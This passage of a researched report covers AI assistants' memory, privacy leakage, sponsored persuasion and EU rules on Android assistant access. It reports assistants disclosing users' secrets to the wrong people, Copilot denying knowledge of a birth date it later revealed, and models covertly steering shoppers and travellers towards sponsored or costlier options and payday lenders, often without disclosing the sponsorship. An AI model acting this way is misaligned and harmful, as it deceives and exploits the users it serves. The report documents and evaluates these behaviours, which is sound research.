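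Results also depended on how the assistants received the facts. In a variant, the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for a summary or rewrite, as Nora might with a landlord's email. Copilot then kept 65% of the facts instead of 40%, and Claude 47% instead of 31%. Claude had stored no names, email addresses or phone numbers from ordinary chats but kept half of the identifying details from pasted text. After full deletion, Copilot answered 2% of direct questions correctly in this variant, against 24% with ordinary chats. The figures come from only two invented people, so such differences may be partly chance, and the ranking of products deserves less weight than the general result.

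The results also depended on how the researchers asked. With its memory on, Copilot replied that it did not know a user's birth date when asked directly, then gave the date in response to a different prompt. An assistant's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it remembers.

In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues tried to get the assistants to send emails containing remembered facts. Only Gemini sent emails on its own. With prompts meant to draw out the facts, 31.9% of its attempts leaked one, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. Gemini mostly protected identity documents and similar identifiers, so its filters seem to target things like passport numbers more than painful events.

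### Telling the wrong person

An assistant can also reveal something it remembers correctly during an ordinary task, even when nobody is trying to extract it. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example very like Nora's case. A user privately tells a colleague about plans to resign, then asks an assistant to draft an email to a manager about future goals. The assistant's draft says that the user has accepted a job elsewhere.

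One experiment measured how often assistants reveal secrets, using 48 fictional users and about 32,000 generated documents, including messages, emails, purchases and chats with an AI. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of people who were allowed to know it. The assistant used *retrieval*, in which a search step finds the documents closest in meaning to the latest message and passes them to the language model, which writes the reply. Another model played an acquaintance of the user and tried to learn a secret in up to ten rounds of conversation.

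On average, the five models tested revealed a complete secret to an acquaintance who shouldn't have known it in 15.8% of conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 26.6% when the acquaintance asked directly, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest, about 6%. The average rate was nearly as high when the acquaintance steered the conversation towards a related subject (15.3%) as when they asked directly (16.3%).

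Adding an instruction to protect secrets reduced the average leak rate to 5.1%. It also reduced how often the assistants wrongly refused to share secrets with people entitled to them, from about 36% to 28%. However, Kimi K2's leak rate for direct questions rose from 14.6% to 18.1%.

With or without the instruction, the search step fetched secret documents in about 62% of turns with people who were not supposed to know them. The model usually kept the secrets out of its replies, but it still received them. This means that an operator's assistant can retrieve an old secret during an unrelated conversation, whoever the other person is.

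Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosures, so their rates exclude heavy hints. But the rates may overstate everyday risk, since most people's acquaintances do not spend ten rounds trying to extract a secret. The models date from 2025, and several were small and cheap. Newer models may disclose less, but the search step would still fetch the secrets unless a developer restricted it with technical safeguards. The researchers used fictional documents because publishing real secrets would have caused the harm they wanted to study.

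### Privacy as a property of the whole system

PrivacyBench's search tool did its job, which was to find related documents, and the language model did its job of writing a fluent reply from them. The leak came from joining the two. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, build their argument on cases like this. A language model may have memorised none of Nora's data in training, yet an assistant built on it can read her calendar and mention a medical appointment in the wrong company. Salha-Galvan and Xu conclude that auditors should examine the whole system over time, and they distinguish four channels through which it can lose private information:

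- *Data-access leakage* happens when a system retrieves or transmits more than the task requires. The secret documents that PrivacyBench's search step fetched are an example, even when the reply did not mention them.
- *Inferential leakage* happens when a system works out a sensitive fact beyond what the user would expect for the task. PRIVA-SEE's guess about ADHD would be one if it came from a calendar app.
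- *Behavioural leakage* happens when other people can learn something from the system's personalised output. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) demonstrates it with advertising: ordinary language models could infer private facts about people from the ads they saw. OpenAI could therefore tell advertisers nothing about Nora, and someone who saw her ads could still learn about her.
- *Compositional leakage* happens when pieces that are harmless separately reveal something together. A calendar entry, an old chat and a week of recommendations might jointly show that she is having medical treatment.

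An assistant can read an appointment, infer a health condition from it, recommend a cushion because of that condition, and over several weeks give anyone who sees its recommendations enough information to identify the condition.

Salha-Galvan and Xu argue, without experiments of their own, that audits should cover the whole system, because a test of one part can be correct and still irrelevant to the user. *Differential privacy*, for instance, is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model, but it doesn't cover what the assistant later reads in that person's inbox. The whole system is much harder to test than a model, however. Salha-Galvan and Xu want auditors to trace which data the system retrieves, which tools receive it and what it keeps. They add the qualification "when accessible", but for the assistants people actually use, only the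 operator can see most of this.

They also accept that inference is not wrong in itself, because an assistant that inferred nothing would be useless. They want auditors to ask whether the task needs the inference and what happens to it afterwards, and to measure usefulness alongside privacy. This approach has the same difficulty as contextual integrity, since people disagree about what a task needs. Nora might want her assistant to consider the physiotherapy sessions when booking a ten-hour drive but not when recommending a chair.

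### Nora's unstated facts

The experiments support some guesses about Nora much better than others.

| Fact she has not stated | Where an operator could find it | Support from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Her gender | Her chats | Good. GPT-4 agreed with human readers 98% of the time, but the model that Zaman and Garimella tested often took women for men |
| Her age | Her chats | Weak to moderate, and worst for people over 45 |
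| That she is in treatment for her back | Weekly calendar entries | Moderate. Radway and colleagues found similar facts, but sometimes about the wrong person |
| That she is interviewing | The recruiter's email, and her phone's location on Thursdays | Plausible. The label "dentist" would mislead a model that read only the calendar |
| Her mother's illness as a reason to move | Her sister's emails | Plausible. PRIVA-SEE found relatives' illnesses in calendars, but it did not read email |
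| Her income | Her chats or her neighbourhood | Weak. Her linked accounts would show it directly |
| How she votes | Her chats | Weak |
| The lowest salary she would accept | Her savings, debts and drafts to the recruiter | None of the experiments tested this |

The last row would be worth the most to an employer or recruiter, but it is the only one with no evidence. It requires predicting what she would do, whereas the experiments mostly tested facts that a person could confirm on a form. The first few rows have much less commercial value, and search engines have inferred that information for years.

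Models did badly at guessing income from conversations, but an operator with access to Nora's bank data doesn't need to guess. Her most valuable private information may be data she technically gave the operator when she connected her accounts.

### Ability and practice

A model can infer Nora's age, but that does not prove that any operator uses one to do so. Staab and colleagues, Zaman and Garimella, and Radway and colleagues all wrote their own prompts and ran them on data they collected. FORGETMENOT tested commercial products, but it measured what the assistants keep and repeat to the same user. Researchers cannot see from a chat window whether another department at the company uses the same facts.

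Company documents give a little evidence of what operators do in practice. OpenAI predicts users' ages, which is an inference of this kind, and its ad system can draw on past chats. Neither practice shows that OpenAI keeps a list of inferred traits for each person.

An ad system may not need to record a fact about a user to target ads based on it. A system that matches conversations to ads by similarity of meaning could show Nora a lumbar cushion without recording that she has a bad back. If she asked the operator for a copy of her profile, it could truthfully send one that didn't mention her back. Researchers could still detect the effect by giving two accounts identical histories, except that only one contains hints of an unstated fact, and comparing the ads and recommendations each account received.

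## Experiments on whether sponsored assistants change choices

An operator earns nothing from working out that Nora has a bad back until that knowledge changes something she does. Outsiders can't easily study such changes on commercial services because they don't know who has paid for what. Researchers have therefore built their own sponsored assistants, choosing the sponsors and writing the instructions. This lets them measure the effect of sponsorship precisely, but only on assistants that nobody uses outside the study.

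### Choosing a book from a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants believed they would receive the book, and learned only after choosing that the researchers had to pay them its price instead. A computer had secretly marked one in five of the displayed titles as sponsored, at random. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and an uninfluenced person would pick one about 20% of the time.

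Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- *Search* was an ordinary results page with the sponsored books at the top.
- *Chat* was an assistant that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- *Persuasion* was the same assistant with an instruction to nudge people towards sponsored books.
- *Labelled persuasion* added a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
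- *Concealed persuasion* told the model to persuade without letting the shopper notice.

Each chat ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
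| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly.

If a book earns its publisher $2, then in the simple bid model, raising the chance of a sale from 20% to 22.4% is worth about 5 cents per shopper, and raising it to 61.2% is worth about 82 cents. Real sales would rise by less, because these shoppers were not spending their own money.

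In the transcripts, the models praised nearly all the sponsored books in superlatives and tied them to the shopper's tastes far more often than they did the other books. They also gave unsponsored books caveats and short, flat descriptions, which predicted a sponsored choice better than any kind of praise did. These are only associations, since each model picked its tactics during the conversation and some shoppers may have invited more persuasion than others. Outright false claims were rare, so an assistant can steer someone without lying, by saying less about the alternatives.

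The label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, less than Salvi and colleagues had predicted, and the drop could be due to chance. They had recruited enough people to detect differences of about 10 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. They tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, on separately recruited groups. With labels, some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

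Participants were poor at detecting sponsored books throughout. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. In the persuasion version, most people failed because they never suspected anything. Only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right about the books 80% of the time. Even when sponsored books were labelled, the average score was only 35.1%, perhaps because some participants did not regard openly labelled promotion as bias.

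When the model hid its intent, the detection score fell to 9.5%, but the share of participants who chose a sponsored book also fell by about 20 percentage points. An operator that wanted to steer people unnoticed would have to give up some influence.

### Whether the steered shoppers lost anything

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 in cash. Depending on the version, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and these differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had really convinced people, arguing that those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

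The result also supports a less flattering reading. In every version, most participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so few seem to have cared much which book they had picked, and weak preferences are easy to change. The cash offer is also a coarse measure, because a participant who would have valued her own choice at $6 and values the sponsored one at $3 keeps the book either way, and her $3 loss isn't recorded. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* says only that the comparison does not show a significant decline in that one outcome.

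Random sponsorship also meant that participants were likely to lose little by following the model's advice, because the books it promoted were as good as any others on the list. An operator that earned commissions would have more reason to promote a worse or more expensive product, such as hotel B in the recommender model.

The book experiment also does not show that people are easy to persuade in general. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered study with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person, or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The study did not involve a sponsor, and people may hold firmer views about giving away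 £97 than about which novel to read next. Deciding on a job offer or a lease is probably more like deciding how to split the £97 than choosing a novel, but nobody has run the book experiment on decisions of that size.

### When the sponsored flight costs twice as much

Other researchers have tested models without human shoppers, on choices where the sponsor's product is plainly worse for the buyer. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the operator that users normally don't see, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model had two to offer, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

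Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The wide differences between models suggest that training matters. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Wu and colleagues then varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the results to a formula:

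log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The number β measures how strongly the model responds to the cost to the user, γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's earnings, and α measures its tendency to favour the sponsor apart from these two effects.

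For most models α was high, β was usually positive, and γ was small or inconsistent. So the models mostly favoured the sponsor because the operator had asked them to, regardless of how much the sponsor paid. An operator weighing commission against user value would take the amount into account. At a 1% commission, a booking site earns $13.50 on a $1,350 ticket, while a $600 alternative would save the traveller $750. To recommend the expensive ticket, the operator would have to value a dollar of commission more than 55 times as much as a dollar of the traveller's money (λ > 55), yet many models recommended it after a mild hint.

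The models' recommendations varied with who was asking. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of users who seemed disadvantaged. In a later replication on GPT-3.5, the gap was much larger when the prompt stated the user's funds. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the expensive flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points. An assistant linked to Nora's bank accounts would have access to her balances.

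In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight as better or disclosed that it was sponsored.

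Operators could reduce the bias with instructions, but not reliably. When the system prompt told models to serve only the customer, many still recommended the sponsored flight, though less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time under that instruction, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why.

### Asking for a comparison table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in May on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

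The researchers then added one short sentence to the user's request, in four versions:

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

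The paper's title credits the table, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone, and that instruction worked nearly as well without one. The request to disregard the operator's preference gives better evidence that users can undo a sponsor's influence, because it did not tell the model which flight to choose.

Nora could use the same trick for a flight, where she knows she wants the lowest price and the assistant has listed all the options. It would help her less with an apartment or a doctor, because she couldn't state the right criterion in one line and a biased assistant could leave the best option out of the table. She would also need to suspect a sponsor, and most participants in the book experiment suspected nothing.

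Maier and colleagues tested a case that the four requests don't cover, a user too pressed to compare options. They instructed models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8% of 1,000. A program counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the rate of this error below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would be compatible with a rate near 10%. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71% of the time.

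The percentages in both studies depend partly on the judge, the model that classifies the replies. On the same 1,000 replies from open models, one judge found a sponsored recommendation in 47%, another in 65% and a third in 71%. In an early run, a judge used up its word allowance before reaching a verdict, and the measured rate dropped to 4.7%. The effect of users' requests was much more stable, and when users asked for a table, the open models' average stayed below 2% with every judge.

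### Personal details or general skill

Nora's intent stream would matter more to advertisers if personal details made ads much more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by language models with ads by people, once with personalisation and once without.

In the experiment on personalised ads, 400 Americans saw one-line advertisements for an invented phone. Humans wrote two of the ads and GPT-3.5 wrote the other two. Each pair had one ad aimed at people high in openness, a taste for new ideas and experiences, and one aimed at people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Participants completed a personality questionnaire at the end.

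When participants chose among all four ads, the model's ads received 51.1% of the choices and the human ads 48.9%, effectively a tie. Matching the ad to the reader helped only for openness. People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the model's openness ad, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Anxious people did not respond better to the ads aimed at them. Their average for the model's ad was lower (3.77 against 4.15), though the difference could be due to chance.

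The second study did not personalise the ads. Another 800 people each saw two complete illustrated ads based on the same persuasion principle, one made by AI and one by humans. They preferred the AI's ad 59.1% of the time. Its lead was largest when the ads appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the product's popularity (62.5%) and disappeared for limited-time offers (51.5%).

The two studies can't settle whether general skill matters more than personal data, because the second also used newer models and added pictures. Both studies measured which ad people liked, with no purchase involved, and neither gave the model personal data comparable to a year of someone's email.

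Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. Meguellati and colleagues review one study in which GPT-4 beat human opponents in about two thirds of debates when it had their demographic details, and others in which tailoring a message added little to a strong generic one. In the book experiment, linking a book to the shopper's tastes predicted a sponsored choice, but less strongly than attaching caveats to the other books. The models in that experiment knew only what the shopper had told them in a few minutes. An assistant can apparently steer people quite well without a profile, and how much a long memory would add is unknown.

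Schneier on Security cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials, which found AI about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later meta-analysis of eight studies, which found no significant difference. An assistant that is only as persuasive as a good salesperson could still have more effect, because it can talk to millions of people at once and many of them regard it as neutral.

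### Noticing an ad inside an answer

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), by Tang, Sun and colleagues, tested a chatbot that put personalised ads in its replies. The ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so a drop in quality would not reveal them. According to a summary by Meguellati and colleagues, users often missed undisclosed ads, but trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive when the ads were disclosed.

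In Meguellati and colleagues' second study, 58.4% of participants correctly identified the AI-made ad, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who identified it chose it about half the time, while those who thought a human had made it chose it 71.5% of the time. The researchers call this gap a penalty for being AI. But participants chose an ad before they were asked which one AI had made, so some may have assumed that AI had made the ad they liked less.

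Under favourable conditions, software finds ads better than people do. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) used 44,727 answers from AI search services. Other language models had inserted an ad in about a third of them. The researchers trained several detectors and then tried to evade them with new ads in different styles. Overt ads praised a product, while covert ads mentioned it in passing as one option among several.

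The best detector, which classified each word fragment in the answer, found at least 98.8% of the ads in every style. A much smaller program, small enough to run on an ordinary phone or laptop, found 91% of familiar ads but only 43% of covert ads written by newer models. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of clean answers. If 100 of every 10,000 answers contained a covert ad, it would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag about 530 others, so most users would soon switch it off.

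Even the best detector might miss the most effective tactics in the book experiment. Heineking and colleagues inserted a promotional passage into a finished answer, which gave detectors something to find. An assistant that steers users by describing rivals briefly and raising a doubt or two about them may leave no such passage. Each sentence could be accurate, and the bias would be visible only when many answers were compared.

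### Ads beneath the answer

ChatGPT's ads work differently from any of these persuasive assistants. They are labelled and appear below the reply, so if OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence answers, a user can ignore an ad and still have the answer she would have received without it. When the persuasion is part of the answer, she can't ignore it without also ignoring the advice.

The best outside evidence supports OpenAI's description of its ad layout. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, by Emma Lurie and colleagues. It found that ChatGPT showed its ads below the reply and separate from the text. An audit of the layout can't show whether advertising influenced the reply itself.

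People seem to prefer this arrangement when they know they are looking at an ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and put the same ad at the start of the answer, early or late inside it, or at the end. Annotators made 18,576 judgements of which version they preferred on measures such as helpfulness, trustworthiness and likelihood of a click. The researchers turned these into scores that sum to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 means no preference.

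| Position | Overall preference, ad unlabelled | Overall preference, ad labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late inside the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| End of the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

When the ad was labeled, placing it at the end of the answer also did best for clicks, so the same placement suited users and advertisers. Without a label, people preferred the ad inside the answer, where it read more smoothly. Readers' comfort is therefore a poor guide to whether an undisclosed ad is acceptable, and an operator that tested its designs only on user satisfaction could end up hiding ads inside answers. Ai and colleagues asked people where they would click but did not record real clicks.

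Ads can also enter an answer through outside tools, without the operator's ad system. Assistants often call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to services, and the model uses what the tools return to write its answer. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. They collected 6,499 ads from 226 of those servers. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The ads changed with the query, even when it was only reworded from a general question to one about buying.

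If a user asks an assistant to find a moving company, a connected tool could return a paid listing that looks like an ordinary result. The assistant's operator might receive no money for the listing and not know it is an ad. Such ads are rare so far, and Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the tools' responses, so nobody knows how often the model passes the ads on or mentions that someone paid for them. Earlier experiments that they summarise found that a "Sponsored" label makes AI agents less likely to choose an item, which gives sellers a reason to omit it. The researchers propose adding a standard marker to each paid item, which the assistant's app would display regardless of what the model wrote.

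### Testing a live service

The experiments show that current models can steer people and will often do so when instructed. The researchers wrote the instructions in every case, and none of the results shows that ChatGPT, Gemini or any other commercial assistant steers its answers towards advertisers. The search and neutral chat versions of the book shop are closer to a service that keeps ads out of its answers, and they moved choices little or not at all. But neither version showed a labelled ad below the reply, as ChatGPT does.

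A researcher could test a live service by buying ads on it. She could take 40 comparable products, advertise a randomly chosen 20 one month, and advertise the other 20 the next. Each month, test accounts with no history would ask the assistant for recommendations in those categories. As in the book experiment, sponsorship would be random, so if the assistant recommended products more often in the months when they had ads, the ads would be the likely reason.

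She would need to know how much answers vary anyway. Pouryousef and colleagues sent each query to the ad-serving tools five times, 15 minutes apart, in fresh sessions. Repeated queries returned almost the same ads, so they could attribute larger differences to the query. Chatbot answers probably vary more. The number of answers required also depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose the assistant normally recommends a product in 20% of answers, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level:

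| Recommendation rate with ads | Answers needed with ads, and again without |
|---|---|
| 61% | about 20 |
| 25% | about 1,100 |
| 22% | about 6,500 |

A researcher would detect steering as strong as in the book experiment within an afternoon. Detecting a slight bias would take thousands of questions, and the operator might notice the researcher's accounts and treat them differently. Besides counting recommendations, the researcher would have to compare the length of each description and the number of caveats in it, since those two features best predicted what people chose.

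Advertising experiments of this kind would miss a general tilt towards shopping that favours no particular company. Comparing accounts with and without ads could reveal such a tilt. The closest match for ChatGPT's ordinary Free plan would be its ad-free version, provided both use the same model. Neither method would show whether users were harmed. To find that out, a researcher would have to recruit real users, randomly assign half of them to see ads, and record what they bought, what they paid and what else was available at the time.

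OpenAI could do the first part much more cheaply by generating answers to the same questions with an advertiser's campaign switched on and off. An outside auditor could choose the questions and inspect both sets of answers. If the two systems are as separate as OpenAI says, the answers should differ only by chance.

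## Market evidence on who controls access to the user

An operator can profile Nora or steer her choices only if she uses its assistant. Her phone came with one already installed. The operating system's maker controls what any other assistant can do on that phone, and the owners of her apps can try to keep assistants out. After a year of use, an assistant's memory of her gives her another reason to stay with it. The evidence on these sources of control comes mostly from regulators, courts and companies' own user counts. It is stronger on who could exclude a rival than on how many users rivals have lost by being excluded.

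### How many people use each assistant

Companies count their users in different ways and choose when to publish the numbers.

| Assistant | Reported users | Period | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1 billion a week | August 2026 | Users worldwide |
| ChatGPT's search function | 159.1 million a month | October 2025 to March 2026 | EU users of web search only |
| Gemini app | More than 750 million a month | End of 2025 | App users, without the AI answers in Google Search |
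| Meta AI | About 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Anyone who used it inside Meta's apps |
| Microsoft Copilot | More than 150 million a month | Autumn 2025 | All of Microsoft's own Copilots, including those for work |

OpenAI discloses a count of ChatGPT's European users under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reports the figure, which leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT without searching (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May) reports that ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025.

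ChatGPT became the largest assistant although OpenAI makes neither a phone nor an operating system, so a company can build a huge audience through a website and an ordinary app. Meta AI's user total suggests that distribution matters too, because Meta put the assistant into apps that billions of people already used. That total includes anyone who tapped the assistant once in a month.

### Defaults and the deals that buy them

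The search market offers the best evidence of what defaults, the options a device uses until its owner changes them, are worth. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) reports that Google paid Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches that came through default placement on Apple's products. Google's payments to Apple exceed $20 billion a year, which at that rate implies more than $55 billion in search revenue. Google also required makers of certified Android phones to preinstall its search engine and put it on the home screen.

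In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through these agreements. Judge Amit Mehta included AI in the remedies. In September 2025 he barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and that December he limited default agreements to one year. Google may still pay for placement. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

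Under these remedies, a phone maker can put a rival assistant next to Gemini, and the rival can bid again each year for the default position. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, for example, open Perplexity when the owner says "Hey Plex". But the remedies concern contracts, and they do not oblige Google to give an assistant that Nora downloads herself the same functions as Gemini.

### What a downloaded assistant cannot do

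Nora could install ChatGPT or Claude on an Android phone in a minute, but according to Scott Morton, as of April 2026 a downloaded assistant could not do several things that Google's could. Holding down the home button opens Google's tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. Detection of the *wake word*, "Hey Google", runs on a low-power chip that keeps listening while the phone sleeps, and Google has closed that chip to outside developers. A central index called AppSearch lets an assistant search data from many apps, but only if it is the phone's default assistant. Google also lets only Gemini use the channels for acting inside other apps, and only its own services use the system that runs Gemini Nano, its small on-device model.

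Suppose Nora is cooking and wants to tell her sister when the recruiter's offer expires. She could ask Gemini aloud, and it could find the date and draft the message. With a downloaded assistant, she would have to wash her hands, open the app, find the email and copy the date across. Each step is a minor nuisance, but she would face them many times a day.

Scott Morton calls the combined effect substantial foreclosure, but accepts that it is not absolute because people can still install rivals as ordinary apps. She bases her case on what rivals cannot do, and does not estimate how many users they lose as a result.

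### The Android decision of July 2026

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to give rivals free and effective interoperability with the operating-system functions that its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Google how to comply with this duty for AI services on Android. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) explains that decisions of this type are binding but carry no fine. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

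The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions. For five of them, Google may demand that a rival first obtain a certificate.

| Function | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button, and use what is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the display off | No |
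| Data stored by apps | Search, in one place, the data that apps and the user agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and sensors to offer suggestions without a request | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions in apps | Carry out tasks such as "send a message" that apps make available | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a hidden window, as a person would | Yes |
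| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same access to the phone's hardware | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

The app actions must cover Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Google must provide all 11 functions for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It may not make rivals go through extra settings screens or reserve a function for the default assistant. When Google adds a capability to one of these functions, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

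Google must deliver nearly everything in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but it has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If Nora lived in Lyon, she could then ask one assistant about her lease and another about her back without changing a setting. Scott Morton considers this important because Google's control of search depended on a single default.

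### What the Commission changed after April

The Commission had published a draft on 27 April and invited comments. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, compares it with the final text. Most deadlines in the draft fell on 1 January 2027, and the final text gave Google seven more months. The draft listed 13 functions. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 in the final text and the Commission counts 11, but little seems to have been dropped. Unprompted suggestions now fall under context-aware intelligence, and access to Google's own apps falls under app actions.

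The certificates are a bigger change. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. It then has four weeks to assess each assistant, so an assistant submitted on the first day could be certified two months before the August deadline. Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

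Wolters Kluwer objects that the five restricted functions include almost everything that lets an assistant perceive and act, and that Google will help decide which of its competitors qualify. Some of the criteria are vague, such as having "advanced reasoning capabilities" and being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It is harder for outsiders to check whether Google has applied such criteria fairly than to check whether a programming interface works. Google approves the other certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

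In its 2025 decision on Apple's iPhone software, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely changed its position because it sees software that acts by itself as riskier than the watches and headphones at issue in Apple's case. That seems a good reason for some screening, but not for letting a competitor do it.

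Outsiders will also find it harder to monitor Google's progress, including rival developers, who have the most reason to complain about delays. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of progress report. Google now has to supply a public version automatically only for the final report on each function, and for the others only if the Commission asks.

### Google's security objection

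Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them, and that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check. In August, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by two Google Android security executives (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), focused on agents that users download themselves. According to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026), Google wants access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls to stay subject to vetting and certification by Google and phone makers.

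An assistant that can operate other apps could read a bank balance and send a message while the phone's owner sleeps. The audit of browser extensions described earlier found that some small operators used broad access carelessly.

But the Commission has already granted much of what Google asks for. A rival may need a certificate before it can operate apps, search their data or change settings, which covers Google's worry about device controls. Google's objection is strongest for ambient data (the live feed from the microphone, camera and screen) and wake-word detection, which are not among the five restricted functions. For these, a rival needs the user's consent and has to obey data protection law, but it doesn't need a certificate. Apple (2026) also warned the Commission about accidental recording by voice-activated assistants in its May comments on the draft.

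Consent is a weak safeguard by itself, because people often don't understand what they are agreeing to, as the PRIVA-SEE experiment suggested.

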